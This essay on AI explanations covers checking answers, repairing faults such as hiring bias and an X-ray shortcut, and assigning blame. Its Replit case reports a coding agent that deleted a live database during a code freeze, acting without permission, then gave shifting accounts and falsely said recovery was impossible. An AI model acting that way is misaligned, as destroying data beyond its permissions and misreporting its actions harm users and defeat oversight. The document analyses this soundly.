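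These experiments used older and mostly simpler systems, but newer studies have looked at language models. *From Plausible to Actionable*, by Elize Herrewijnen and three co-authors, summarises some of them. Two studies from 2026, one by Palta and colleagues and one by Fan and colleagues, found that a model's explanation often persuaded people even when its answer was wrong. Ajwani and colleagues had named this "adversarial helpfulness" in 2025, meaning an explanation that makes a wrong answer look right. Language models also tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations more convincing to people who already hold the same view. Expertise may offer some protection, since a doctor might spot a made-up claim in technical language that impresses a patient.

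### When an explanation helps

To explain these results, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is much quicker than finding one, and the check doesn't depend on how the AI found it.

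The check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that every other path is blocked. The check also has to fit the question. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest, a path to that exit won't show that it is the nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would.

Even a bad system can be useful if people can check its answers. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, the user is right with probability h when working alone, and she can always tell whether the AI is right. She accepts its correct answers and works out the rest herself, so

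accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

provided that she does equally well on the questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right only 10% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, together they score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Highlighted words in a film review don't let a reader check whether an AI has classified the review correctly. A reviewer may praise the special effects at length and end by calling the film terrible. If an AI highlights the praise and answers "positive", the highlights may show exactly what influenced it, but the reader has to read the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong. By contrast, an encyclopedia sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to check an answer about his birthplace, if the reader trusts the encyclopedia.

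Fok and Weld collected 29 published tests of explanations. They judged that in five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well without explanations.

This perfect fit is somewhat suspect because Fok and Weld were sorting studies whose results had already appeared, and some of the sorting is debatable. They say that readers can't use a written argument about a long document to verify an answer, but can use an interactive one. That may be true, since a reader can ask an interactive system where to look, but someone who didn't know the results might have sorted these studies differently.

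Fok and Weld list medicine among the fields where explanations usually don't allow verification. The best evidence against the theory comes from that field, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

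Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. They also didn't seem more gullible, since they accepted about 30% of its wrong diagnoses, much the same as the diagnosis-only group.

This is encouraging, but GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of diagnoses correct, compared with 75%). One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning. Another found no significant effect when restricted to cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, but that restriction also removed cases where the explanation might have made the most difference.

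The experiment may not contradict the theory. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows fluid around the lung can look for the fluid, so the explanation allows her some verification. But if researchers can call any explanation that helps "verifiable" after seeing the results, no result could count against the theory. A fair test would have other people rate, before the experiment begins, how checkable the explanations are.

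### Weighing an explanation and acting on it

Herrewijnen and her co-authors want people to treat a model's self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than accounts of how the model reached its answer. A medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could generate arguments for different sides of a question. Yet *From Plausible to Actionable* also states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". It is hard to see why an explanation has to be faithful if it is only an argument.

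Separating the two uses removes part of the conflict. Herrewijnen and her co-authors also want language models to put technical explanations of AI decisions into plain language for non-experts. An applicant who was refused a loan will treat such a summary as a report about the lender's model and act on it, so a false one can harm her. The warning is right in her case but wrong for an argument whose reader has checked every step, as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

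Most arguments can be only partly checked. A doctor may be able to confirm three of the five findings that a model cites but have to rely on the model for the other two, so she needs some evidence that it is reliable.

She could also confirm all five findings and still get the diagnosis wrong, because the explanation left out a sixth that was evidence against that diagnosis. A faithful explanation would help with some omissions. If the model had based its diagnosis on the patient's age, a faithful explanation would include this, which might make her suspicious. But if the model had not used the sixth finding, a faithful explanation would leave it out too, so she has to look for evidence against the diagnosis to catch the omission.

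The group of radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses did badly, even though having the model present several options sounds like a good way to prompt that search and fits the pilot study with highlighted beer reviews. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they followed it 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% if it wasn't. Each group saw only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so these figures are rough. GPT-4 also ranked the five diagnoses, and a model that listed the evidence without ranking them might mislead people less. *From Plausible to Actionable* is an opinion paper that doesn't test its proposals, but it recommends experiments that measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

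### Deciding what to check

Suppose a shop owner wants to know whether she can move out of her shop on June 30 without a penalty. Given her lease, a language model outputs "yes" and a four-step explanation.

| Step in the explanation | Independent check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 14 lets her leave with three months' notice | Read clause 14 | Two minutes |
| Notice by March 31 is early enough for June 30 | Count the months | A few seconds |
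| Nothing else in the lease prevents this | Read the whole lease | An hour |
| A court would enforce clause 14 | Ask a lawyer | £200 |

She could go about it like this:

1. Write down exactly what she plans to rely on. "I can leave on June 30 without paying anything" is a stronger claim than "the lease has a break clause". As with a Lean proof, the argument may be sound and support only the weaker one.
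2. Form her own view before reading the explanation, if she can. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an explanation first stuck too closely to it.
3. Find a check for each step that doesn't depend on the model. Asking the same model whether it is sure is not independent, because it may repeat the mistake.
4. Start with the cheap checks that could sink the whole answer. If clause 14 is about parking, she can stop there.
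5. Look for what the explanation leaves out. Clause 22 might say that a tenant with unpaid rent can't use clause 14. Then the first two steps would be correct and the answer would still be wrong.
6. Pay for an expensive check only if it is likely to save more than it costs.

The last step needs a rough calculation. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is still wrong after the cheaper checks, d is the chance that this check would reveal the error, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is its cost. If leaving wrongly would cost her £9,000, the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a lawyer would catch 80% of such errors, the lawyer saves her £360 on average for a fee of £200. If the chance of error is only 1%, the saving is £72 and she can reasonably skip the lawyer. She should be wary of guessing a low p because the explanation sounded good.

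Some answers can't be checked in advance. Two loan applicants can have identical files, yet one may repay while the other defaults, so no explanation can prove which will happen. A lender should then give the explanation little weight and look at how often the system has been right about similar applicants. Fok and Weld recommend relying on either the person or the AI, whichever is likely to do better in the case at hand. A photographer does this when she trusts a camera's automatic exposure in most scenes but overrides it in snow, where she has learned it is unreliable. How much to rely on a system can also depend on which answer it gives. If it almost never approves a bad loan but often refuses good ones, a loan officer can accept its approvals and spend her time on the refusals.

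If there is no such record either, she has only the system's answer to go on. She can ask someone who hasn't seen the answer, or choose an option she can reverse, such as offering a smaller loan first. If the decision is serious and she can do neither, she should make it as she would have without the AI.

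## Finding and repairing a fault in a system

Repairing a fault requires more from an explanation than checking an answer does. An engineer who wants a model to stop making a mistake has to change whatever causes it. If she changes something else, the fault remains, but she may believe she has fixed it.

### From an error to a repair

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a system in which AI agents investigate odd behaviour by other models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain some computer code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function really returns 2 to 11, because it picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The investigation went through the usual steps of debugging:

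1. **Reproduce the error.** Over 30 runs of the same prompt, Gemma made the mistake 26 times.
2. **Form a causal hypothesis.** The names "max" and "min" suggest the ends of a range, so Gemma may have gone by the names and skipped the arithmetic.
3. **Intervene.** The agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest alone. Gemma then made the mistake once in 30 runs.
4. **Test on fresh cases.** "Upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

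At the second step, an unfaithful explanation is usually harmless because it supplies a guess, and the third step will expose a bad one. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) supports this with experiments on 720 small models trained to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, and others learned to cite a false one confidently. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. True explanations raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. False ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, which could be chance. The investigator could compare each explanation with the ten decisions, which probably protected it from being misled.

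Knowing where to look for a fault can save a lot of work. In *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026), AI agents tried to repair small models whose weights the researchers had damaged. A one-sentence hint about which statistic of the weights to examine improved the repaired models' accuracy by 19.66 percentage points, while a similar hint about an irrelevant statistic improved it by 0.65. The researchers knew the fault when they wrote the useful hint, but an engineer normally wouldn't.

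An unfaithful explanation does more damage at the other steps. At the first step, neutral-sounding reasons can persuade the engineer that there is no error to look for. At the third, she may edit the wrong part of the system because the explanation named it. At the fourth, she may read the model's new explanations instead of testing its new decisions, and so judge a repair successful when it has changed only the wording.

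### Bias in screening job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a fault that did not show up in language models' own reasoning. They gave the models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé appeared in versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate.

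Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple test, these warnings seemed to work. Then Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates.

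| Setting, with anti-bias warnings throughout | Gap |
|---|---|
| Four open-weight models, simple prompt | About 2 points or less |
| The same models, with details about Meta | Up to 11 points |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with details about Meta | 6–9 points |
| The open-weight models after an internal edit | Usually under 1 point, always under 2.5 |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps between men and women were generally smaller. Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning before their answer removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

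Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages on Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which were an obvious possible cause of the bias, but the bias stayed about the same size. An employer that had assumed those passages were the cause would have rewritten its careers page with little effect on the bias.

The models' reasoning did not help find the fault. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. It accepted "Tamika Williams", reasoning that her skills from government work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

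The repair changed the models' internal activity:

1. Karvonen and Marks ran a model on invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged its activity for each group.
2. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave a "race direction". They found a "gender direction" in the same way.
3. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the groups.

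For one direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the model's activity at one point, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint. If the two groups average 4 and 2 along the race direction, every candidate gets a 3, whatever the résumé suggests about race.

The edit also worked when the résumé had no name but listed an alumni group from a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the direction carries information about race, not just names. It also shows why removing names from résumés may not be enough.

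The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of candidates accepted by Gemma 3 12B from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made this model more lenient in general. Raising the less favoured group to the other's level lifts the average by only half the gap, which is about 6 points for a gap of 12.

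Later studies have confirmed the bias but found smaller effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same résumé data, letting them reason first. Most favoured women and candidates with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points, usually without citing race or sex as a reason. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Newer models favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points or showed no clear gap, and GPT-5.4-mini showed none for race or sex. This second study's prompts named the employer but didn't describe its culture or demand only the top 10% of candidates, so a model that showed no gap could still be biased in a more realistic setting.

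These studies repeat the test for bias but not the repair. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) offers some indirect support for the repair, because adjusting an internal "expertise" direction changed how often models hired people. An employer that rents a model such as Claude or Gemini can't make such edits, since they require access to the weights. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that prompt instructions are one of the few remedies such customers have. Asking the model for reasons is not a dependable remedy, since it tended to increase bias in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models.

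### Two medical models

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is an older case in which people found the true cause. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the case to the mid-1990s, when researchers wanted to predict which patients could safely stay at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. A less accurate system produced readable rules, and its rule about asthma stood out.

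The rule described the records correctly, but someone had to know that intensive care had influenced them. Even a perfect account of a model's mechanism leaves out facts like this, because they concern how the data were produced.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data. They still rejected the networks because the networks might have similar faults that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network could have learned to send them home.

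Caruana and his co-authors later built a model that scores each factor on its own graph, along with a few pairs of factors, and adds up the scores. A doctor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which suggested two more faults. The readable model was slightly more accurate than the conventional alternatives they tried on those data.

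Zech and his colleagues found a different shortcut in chest X-rays (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018). The small metal markers that radiographers put on the image to show left and right often differed between hospitals, so a model could easily identify an image's source. Pneumonia was also much more common in one hospital system's images than in the other's. A rule that ignored the image and used only each system's pneumonia rate scored 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore score well on the combined data by recognising the hospital, then do badly at a new one.

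### Whether explanations reveal an unknown cue

Zech's team knew to suspect that the model was using the hospital as a cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations would reveal such a cue to someone who didn't suspect it.

They planted a cue in the training images for one category, such as a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images made it switch to that category more than 85% of the time. Then they compared explanations of faulty and normal models, using three kinds of method:

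- feature attribution, shown as heat maps;
- concept tests, which measure how much an output depends on a concept the user names;
- rankings of the training images that most influenced an output.

When an image contained the tag, heat maps for the faulty model highlighted it. But heat maps for normal models often highlighted it too, even though those models didn't use the tag. When the images had no tag, the heat maps gave little sign that anything was wrong with the faulty model. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

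In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible cues, people given any of the three kinds of explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people given no explanation, so the explanations made them somewhat more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject it. Among people who were warned, only the group given concept tests rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

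Some researchers have been more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing how well different methods detect unknown cues, and suggests in its subtitle that some of them "may be effective". But newer tools have not clearly outperformed simple ones either. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity down into features that people can often recognise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found it promising for spotting misleading cues until they got similar results with simpler methods.

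Karvonen, Ong and their co-authors tested sparse autoencoders and two other tools that read a model's activity. An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, as renaming the parameters did for Gemma. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

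All three tools had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a strange habit. Such a habit shows up inside the model as a concept that is out of place, whereas the cause of an ordinary fault is often part of the prompt. In *Pando*, too, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. The only internal methods that helped were those that measure how sensitive the output is to each input, which added 3 to 5 points when the model's own explanations were missing or false.

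These tools might still be useful for guessing at causes. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour, and Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone.

### Repair without a mechanism

Many engineers would collect examples of the error, retrain the model on correct answers and check that the error has gone, without looking for the mechanism that caused it.

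In *EvalRx*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can repair a model without establishing what caused the fault. The system proposes a cause, sets a test for it in advance, tries a repair and compares the repaired model with the original on new cases. In one example, a small Gemma 4 model answered 43.0% of questions about audio correctly. The system rejected one hypothesis and could not confirm two others. It still found a procedure that made the model verify its answer before committing to it, and accuracy rose to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues call this an empirical repair and don't claim to know the cause.

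Liu and colleagues report two other repairs with supported diagnoses, one of which raised accuracy on questions about charts from 49.2% to 79.7%. But the system generally tested its diagnoses on the same cases that had suggested them, which makes a false diagnosis more likely to pass. The repairs had to succeed on new cases, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for the diagnoses. Liu and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with searching for repairs without a diagnosis.

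Training a model to explain errors can make it worse at repairing them. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), a model trained only to repair faulty proofs fixed 31.2% on the first try, while one also trained to explain the errors fixed 27.4%. But the second model's explanations helped another model, which fixed 29% of proofs with them and 4% with explanations from the second model's untrained version. Lean checks every repaired proof, so a bad explanation can waste time but can't get a faulty proof accepted.

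An engineer can repair a fault well enough without knowing its mechanism if they know what the fault looks like and can test for it wherever it matters. Suppose a bank's model misreads incomes written with a comma, so that £30,000 becomes £30. The bank can retrain the model on thousands of applications with incomes written this way and test it on new ones. If the model makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 tests.

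This figure holds only for applications like those in the test. It doesn't show how the system handles incomes written in another currency, and more tests with pounds wouldn't change that. The warnings against bias failed in a similar way, passing every simple test but no longer working when the prompt described a real company.

A repair that addresses the underlying cause is more likely to work in conditions nobody tested. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that repaired a damaged copy of itself by examining statistics of the copy's weights. Although the repair was developed and tested only on written maths problems, it also raised the copy's accuracy on questions with images from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

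Researchers are also trying to expose faults without knowing what triggers them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviour. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has fully compared it with other auditing methods.

The evidence that looking inside a model leads to better repairs is mixed. The hiring study is the strongest evidence that it does, because the internal edit worked where four warnings had failed. But Karvonen and Marks compared the edit only with prompts, and retraining on fair decisions might have worked as well. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders with better-labelled features could control a model's output about as well as a form of retraining that takes little compute.

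Internal repair is easier if the developers planned for it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a knee X-ray model that first identifies medical signs chosen by experts and bases its prediction on them. Correcting the signs made its predictions more accurate. But experts have to define and label the signs, and that work often doesn't carry over to another task.

### A classifier that fails in a second hospital

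Suppose a model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. It is right 93% of the time in hospital A, where it was trained, and 74% in hospital B. Its heat maps highlight the lungs in both hospitals, so a manager concludes that the model is using the right part of the image and that B's patients must be harder to diagnose.

The engineer first reproduces the fault on 1,000 new images from B. The model gets 260 wrong, and in 250 of these it clears a patient who has pneumonia. Then she tests the possible causes one at a time.

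| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists relabel 200 of B's images without seeing the model's answers | They change two labels | Wrong labels are not the main cause |
| Compare patients who are equally ill | The gap is still 19 points | Harder cases are not the cause |
| Blank out everything except the lungs | Accuracy is 92% in A and 73% in B | Hospital markers are not the cause |
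| Add the grain of a portable X-ray machine to A's clear images of healthy patients | The share flagged rises from 2% to 52% | Grain affects the answer |
| Brighten the same images slightly instead | The share flagged rises from 2% to 3% | Not just any change has this effect |

She tested the grain because hospital A uses a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and its images are grainier. The model had learned to treat grain as a sign of pneumonia. The heat maps correctly showed that the model used the lung area, but they couldn't show that it was responding to grain there rather than to signs of disease.

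She still has to check that grain accounts for the whole gap. In hospital A, 90% of images fit the pattern (grainy and ill, or clear and healthy). The model gets 98% of those right and 48% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 48%, or 93%. Hospital B uses a fixed machine for everyone, so all its images are clear, and only the 52% of patients without pneumonia fit the pattern. If grain is the cause, accuracy there should be 0.52 × 98% + 0.48 × 48%, or 74%, which is what she found.

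She repairs the model by retraining it on images with grain added at random, so that grain no longer predicts illness. On new images, it scores 91% in A, 89% in B and 88% in C, a third hospital that was not involved in the work. The small drop in A is expected, because grain did help to predict pneumonia there.

She could instead have added B's images to the training data without looking for the cause. That might have raised accuracy in B to 90%. But hospital C uses portable machines for everyone, and a model that still associated grain with pneumonia could have flagged many healthy patients there. If only A and B will ever use the model, and neither changes its machines, the quicker repair would be good enough.

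## Deciding who is to blame after harm

The engineer who traced the pneumonia model's errors to grainy X-rays learned how to repair it, but not who was to blame when it wrongly cleared patients in hospital B. Blame depends on what happened to those patients, what caused it, who could have foreseen or prevented it, and occasionally what somebody intended.

| Question | Best evidence in hospital B | What the model's own explanation adds |
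|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Stored images and scores, and the times when doctors saw them | A lead, if some of the records are missing |
| What caused it? | Tests that change one thing, such as the grain | A hypothesis to test |
| Who could have foreseen or prevented it? | The developer's test reports, the hospital's purchase papers, complaints from staff | Evidence of what the doctors had in front of them |
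| What did anyone intend? | Messages, instructions and earlier decisions | Very little, because it describes the model and not the people |

When judging whether a doctor could have foreseen the harm, it matters when she saw the explanation. The heat maps in hospital B highlighted the lungs, which gave doctors a reason to trust the model. If a doctor saw one before she sent a patient home, that helps excuse her, even though the map misled her. A heat map produced for the inquiry a month later can't excuse her, however faithful it is.

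The law doesn't treat an AI system as a person who can be at fault, so blame falls on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. The developer may have known that hospital A used its portable machine only for very ill patients. The hospital may have skipped a trial on its own images, or a doctor may have ignored obvious symptoms. Investigators can learn all this from emails and test reports, but usually not from the model's account of its reasoning.

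### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which wrote software from his instructions in ordinary English. The agent deleted a live database after he had told it to change nothing more without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The app was only a demonstration, but the data were real, and Lemkin estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

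The agent's account changed as Lemkin questioned it. In a message quoted by Hackaday (2025), the agent said that the database appeared empty and that "something happened" to clear it. Lemkin then asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its offences, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When he asked it to rate how bad this was, it answered 95 out of 100.

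| What the agent's messages claimed | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| "Something happened" that cleared the data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted it |
| It ran the command "npm run db:push" without permission | Masad's statement fits this but doesn't name the command |
| It "panicked" when the database appeared empty | Nothing confirms or refutes this |
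| Nobody could restore the data | Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature |

Lemkin's question already contained the answer, and language models tend to agree with their users, so the confession is weak evidence by itself. The story about panic is also odd, because the agent supposedly ran the command after the database looked empty, yet the command is supposed to have emptied it. Perhaps an earlier query had returned nothing for some other reason. A timestamped log would show whether the empty result came before the command, but Lemkin published screenshots, and The Stack notes that he didn't post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Masad promised a full post-mortem.

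The false claim about recovery could have done the most damage, because Lemkin might have given up on data he could still get back. The agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and posted on July 19 that it had worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025). Replit had already documented that a rollback covered database changes, but Hackaday still repeated as fact that no such feature existed.

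SaaStr's account calls the claim deception, but missing documentation could also explain it. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. A model without the relevant documentation can easily give a confident wrong answer. Whether or not this was the whole cause, someone at Replit could have fixed the missing access beforehand.

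Blame here depends mostly on how people had set things up. The app used one database for preview, testing and live data. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025) that developers had previously had to separate the databases themselves. Lemkin hadn't realised that his weren't separate, and SaaStr asks in its own write-up, "Our fault?" An experienced programmer probably should have checked. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the service with the story of a manager who had no coding skills, so it could expect customers who wouldn't know to check. That seems a good reason to put most of the blame on Replit.

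The agent's confession adds nothing to this argument and may distract from it, because "I panicked" suggests a character flaw in something that nobody can punish. Replit responded by separating the databases automatically, and now tells customers that its editor works on a development database, so changes there don't directly alter live data. To make that repair, the company had to know that the agent could reach the live data, but not why it ran the command.

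### Liability without a full causal story

Courts have long had to compensate people who can't explain how they were hurt. Under strict liability, someone whose new kettle explodes has to show that it was defective and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to show that anyone at the factory was careless.

Another rule helps people who do have to prove negligence. In Byrne v. Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a passer-by, who had no idea what had gone wrong inside. The court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses without negligence, so the owner had to answer the claim. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself". Traditionally, it applies only if the accident is of a kind that doesn't usually happen without negligence, the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and the injured person didn't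 bring it about.

This rule fits AI systems badly. A carefully built medical model still misses some illnesses, so one missed illness doesn't suggest carelessness. The company that trained the model may also share control with another that built it into a product and the hospital that chose the settings.

The EU's revised law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has more suitable rules. It counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. Suppose an AI app that sets insulin doses gives a man far too much, and he ends up in hospital without knowing why the app chose that dose.

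1. He gives the court enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as his dose history and hospital records. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form that he can understand if that is proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes this if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
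3. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the overdose if overdoses are typical of that kind of defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the overdose, is likely. The court then presumes whatever he couldn't prove.
5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

So the man can win without a faithful explanation of the dose, and the manufacturer has a motive to produce one if it would show that the app worked properly. The app's own explanation could still affect the result. Suppose it displayed "Dose based on the 90 grams of carbohydrate you entered". The court may reduce his compensation if he was partly at fault, so it matters whether he typed 90 or 9. The input log should show which.

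The directive covers products that go on sale or into use after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from December 9. Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4. Private parties normally can't sue each other under a directive until national law implements it, so an injured person in a late country may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

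The new rules also leave out a lot of harm. They cover only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Lemkin's business records wouldn't qualify. Neither would lost money by itself, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so a refused loan applicant would get nothing under this directive. *Agents IA* also notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

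In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law to the AI Act that would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by someone's careless use of AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

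### When an employer gives a false reason

These shortcuts work because the law only has to decide who pays for a defect. But a claim of intentional discrimination depends on the employer's real reason. An employer may reject someone for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, but not for her race, and employers rarely admit to an illegal reason.

American courts usually approach the problem through McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer and protested against its treatment of Black workers. When he applied for a new opening, the company rejected him and blamed his part in an illegal protest that had blocked roads to the plant. The Supreme Court set out how such a case should proceed:

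1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for rejecting him. It has to offer some evidence for the reason but doesn't have to prove that it was the real one.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext. He has to prove discrimination in the end.

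Green lost when the case went back for trial, because the judge believed the company. Courts have since adapted the first step to other kinds of discrimination. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard.

In Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products (2000), the Court considered what a false reason proves. A toilet seat manufacturer fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, saying he had kept poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager had told him he was too old for the job. A jury found age discrimination. An appeals court overturned the verdict, partly because it reasoned that a false reason didn't show that age was the true one.

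The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. If an employee has established the basic case and the jury disbelieves the employer's reason, the jury may infer discrimination without further proof. A person who lies about an important fact may be hiding guilt. The employer is also in the best position to know why it acted, so once the jury rejects its explanation, discrimination may be the most likely remaining explanation.

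The jury doesn't have to draw that inference. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a judge disbelieved an employer's reasons for firing a Black prison officer but thought personal dislike might have motivated the decision. The Supreme Court held that the judge could rule for the employer. In *Reeves*, the Court added that an employee could still lose if, for example, the record conclusively showed some other lawful reason.

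A false reason is weaker evidence of wrongdoing when it comes from a language model. Suppose a recruiter repeats a model's claim that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience. She isn't well placed to know the true reason, and if she believes the model's claim, she isn't lying to cover anything up. Many federal courts already accept an employer's mistaken reason if the employer honestly believed it.

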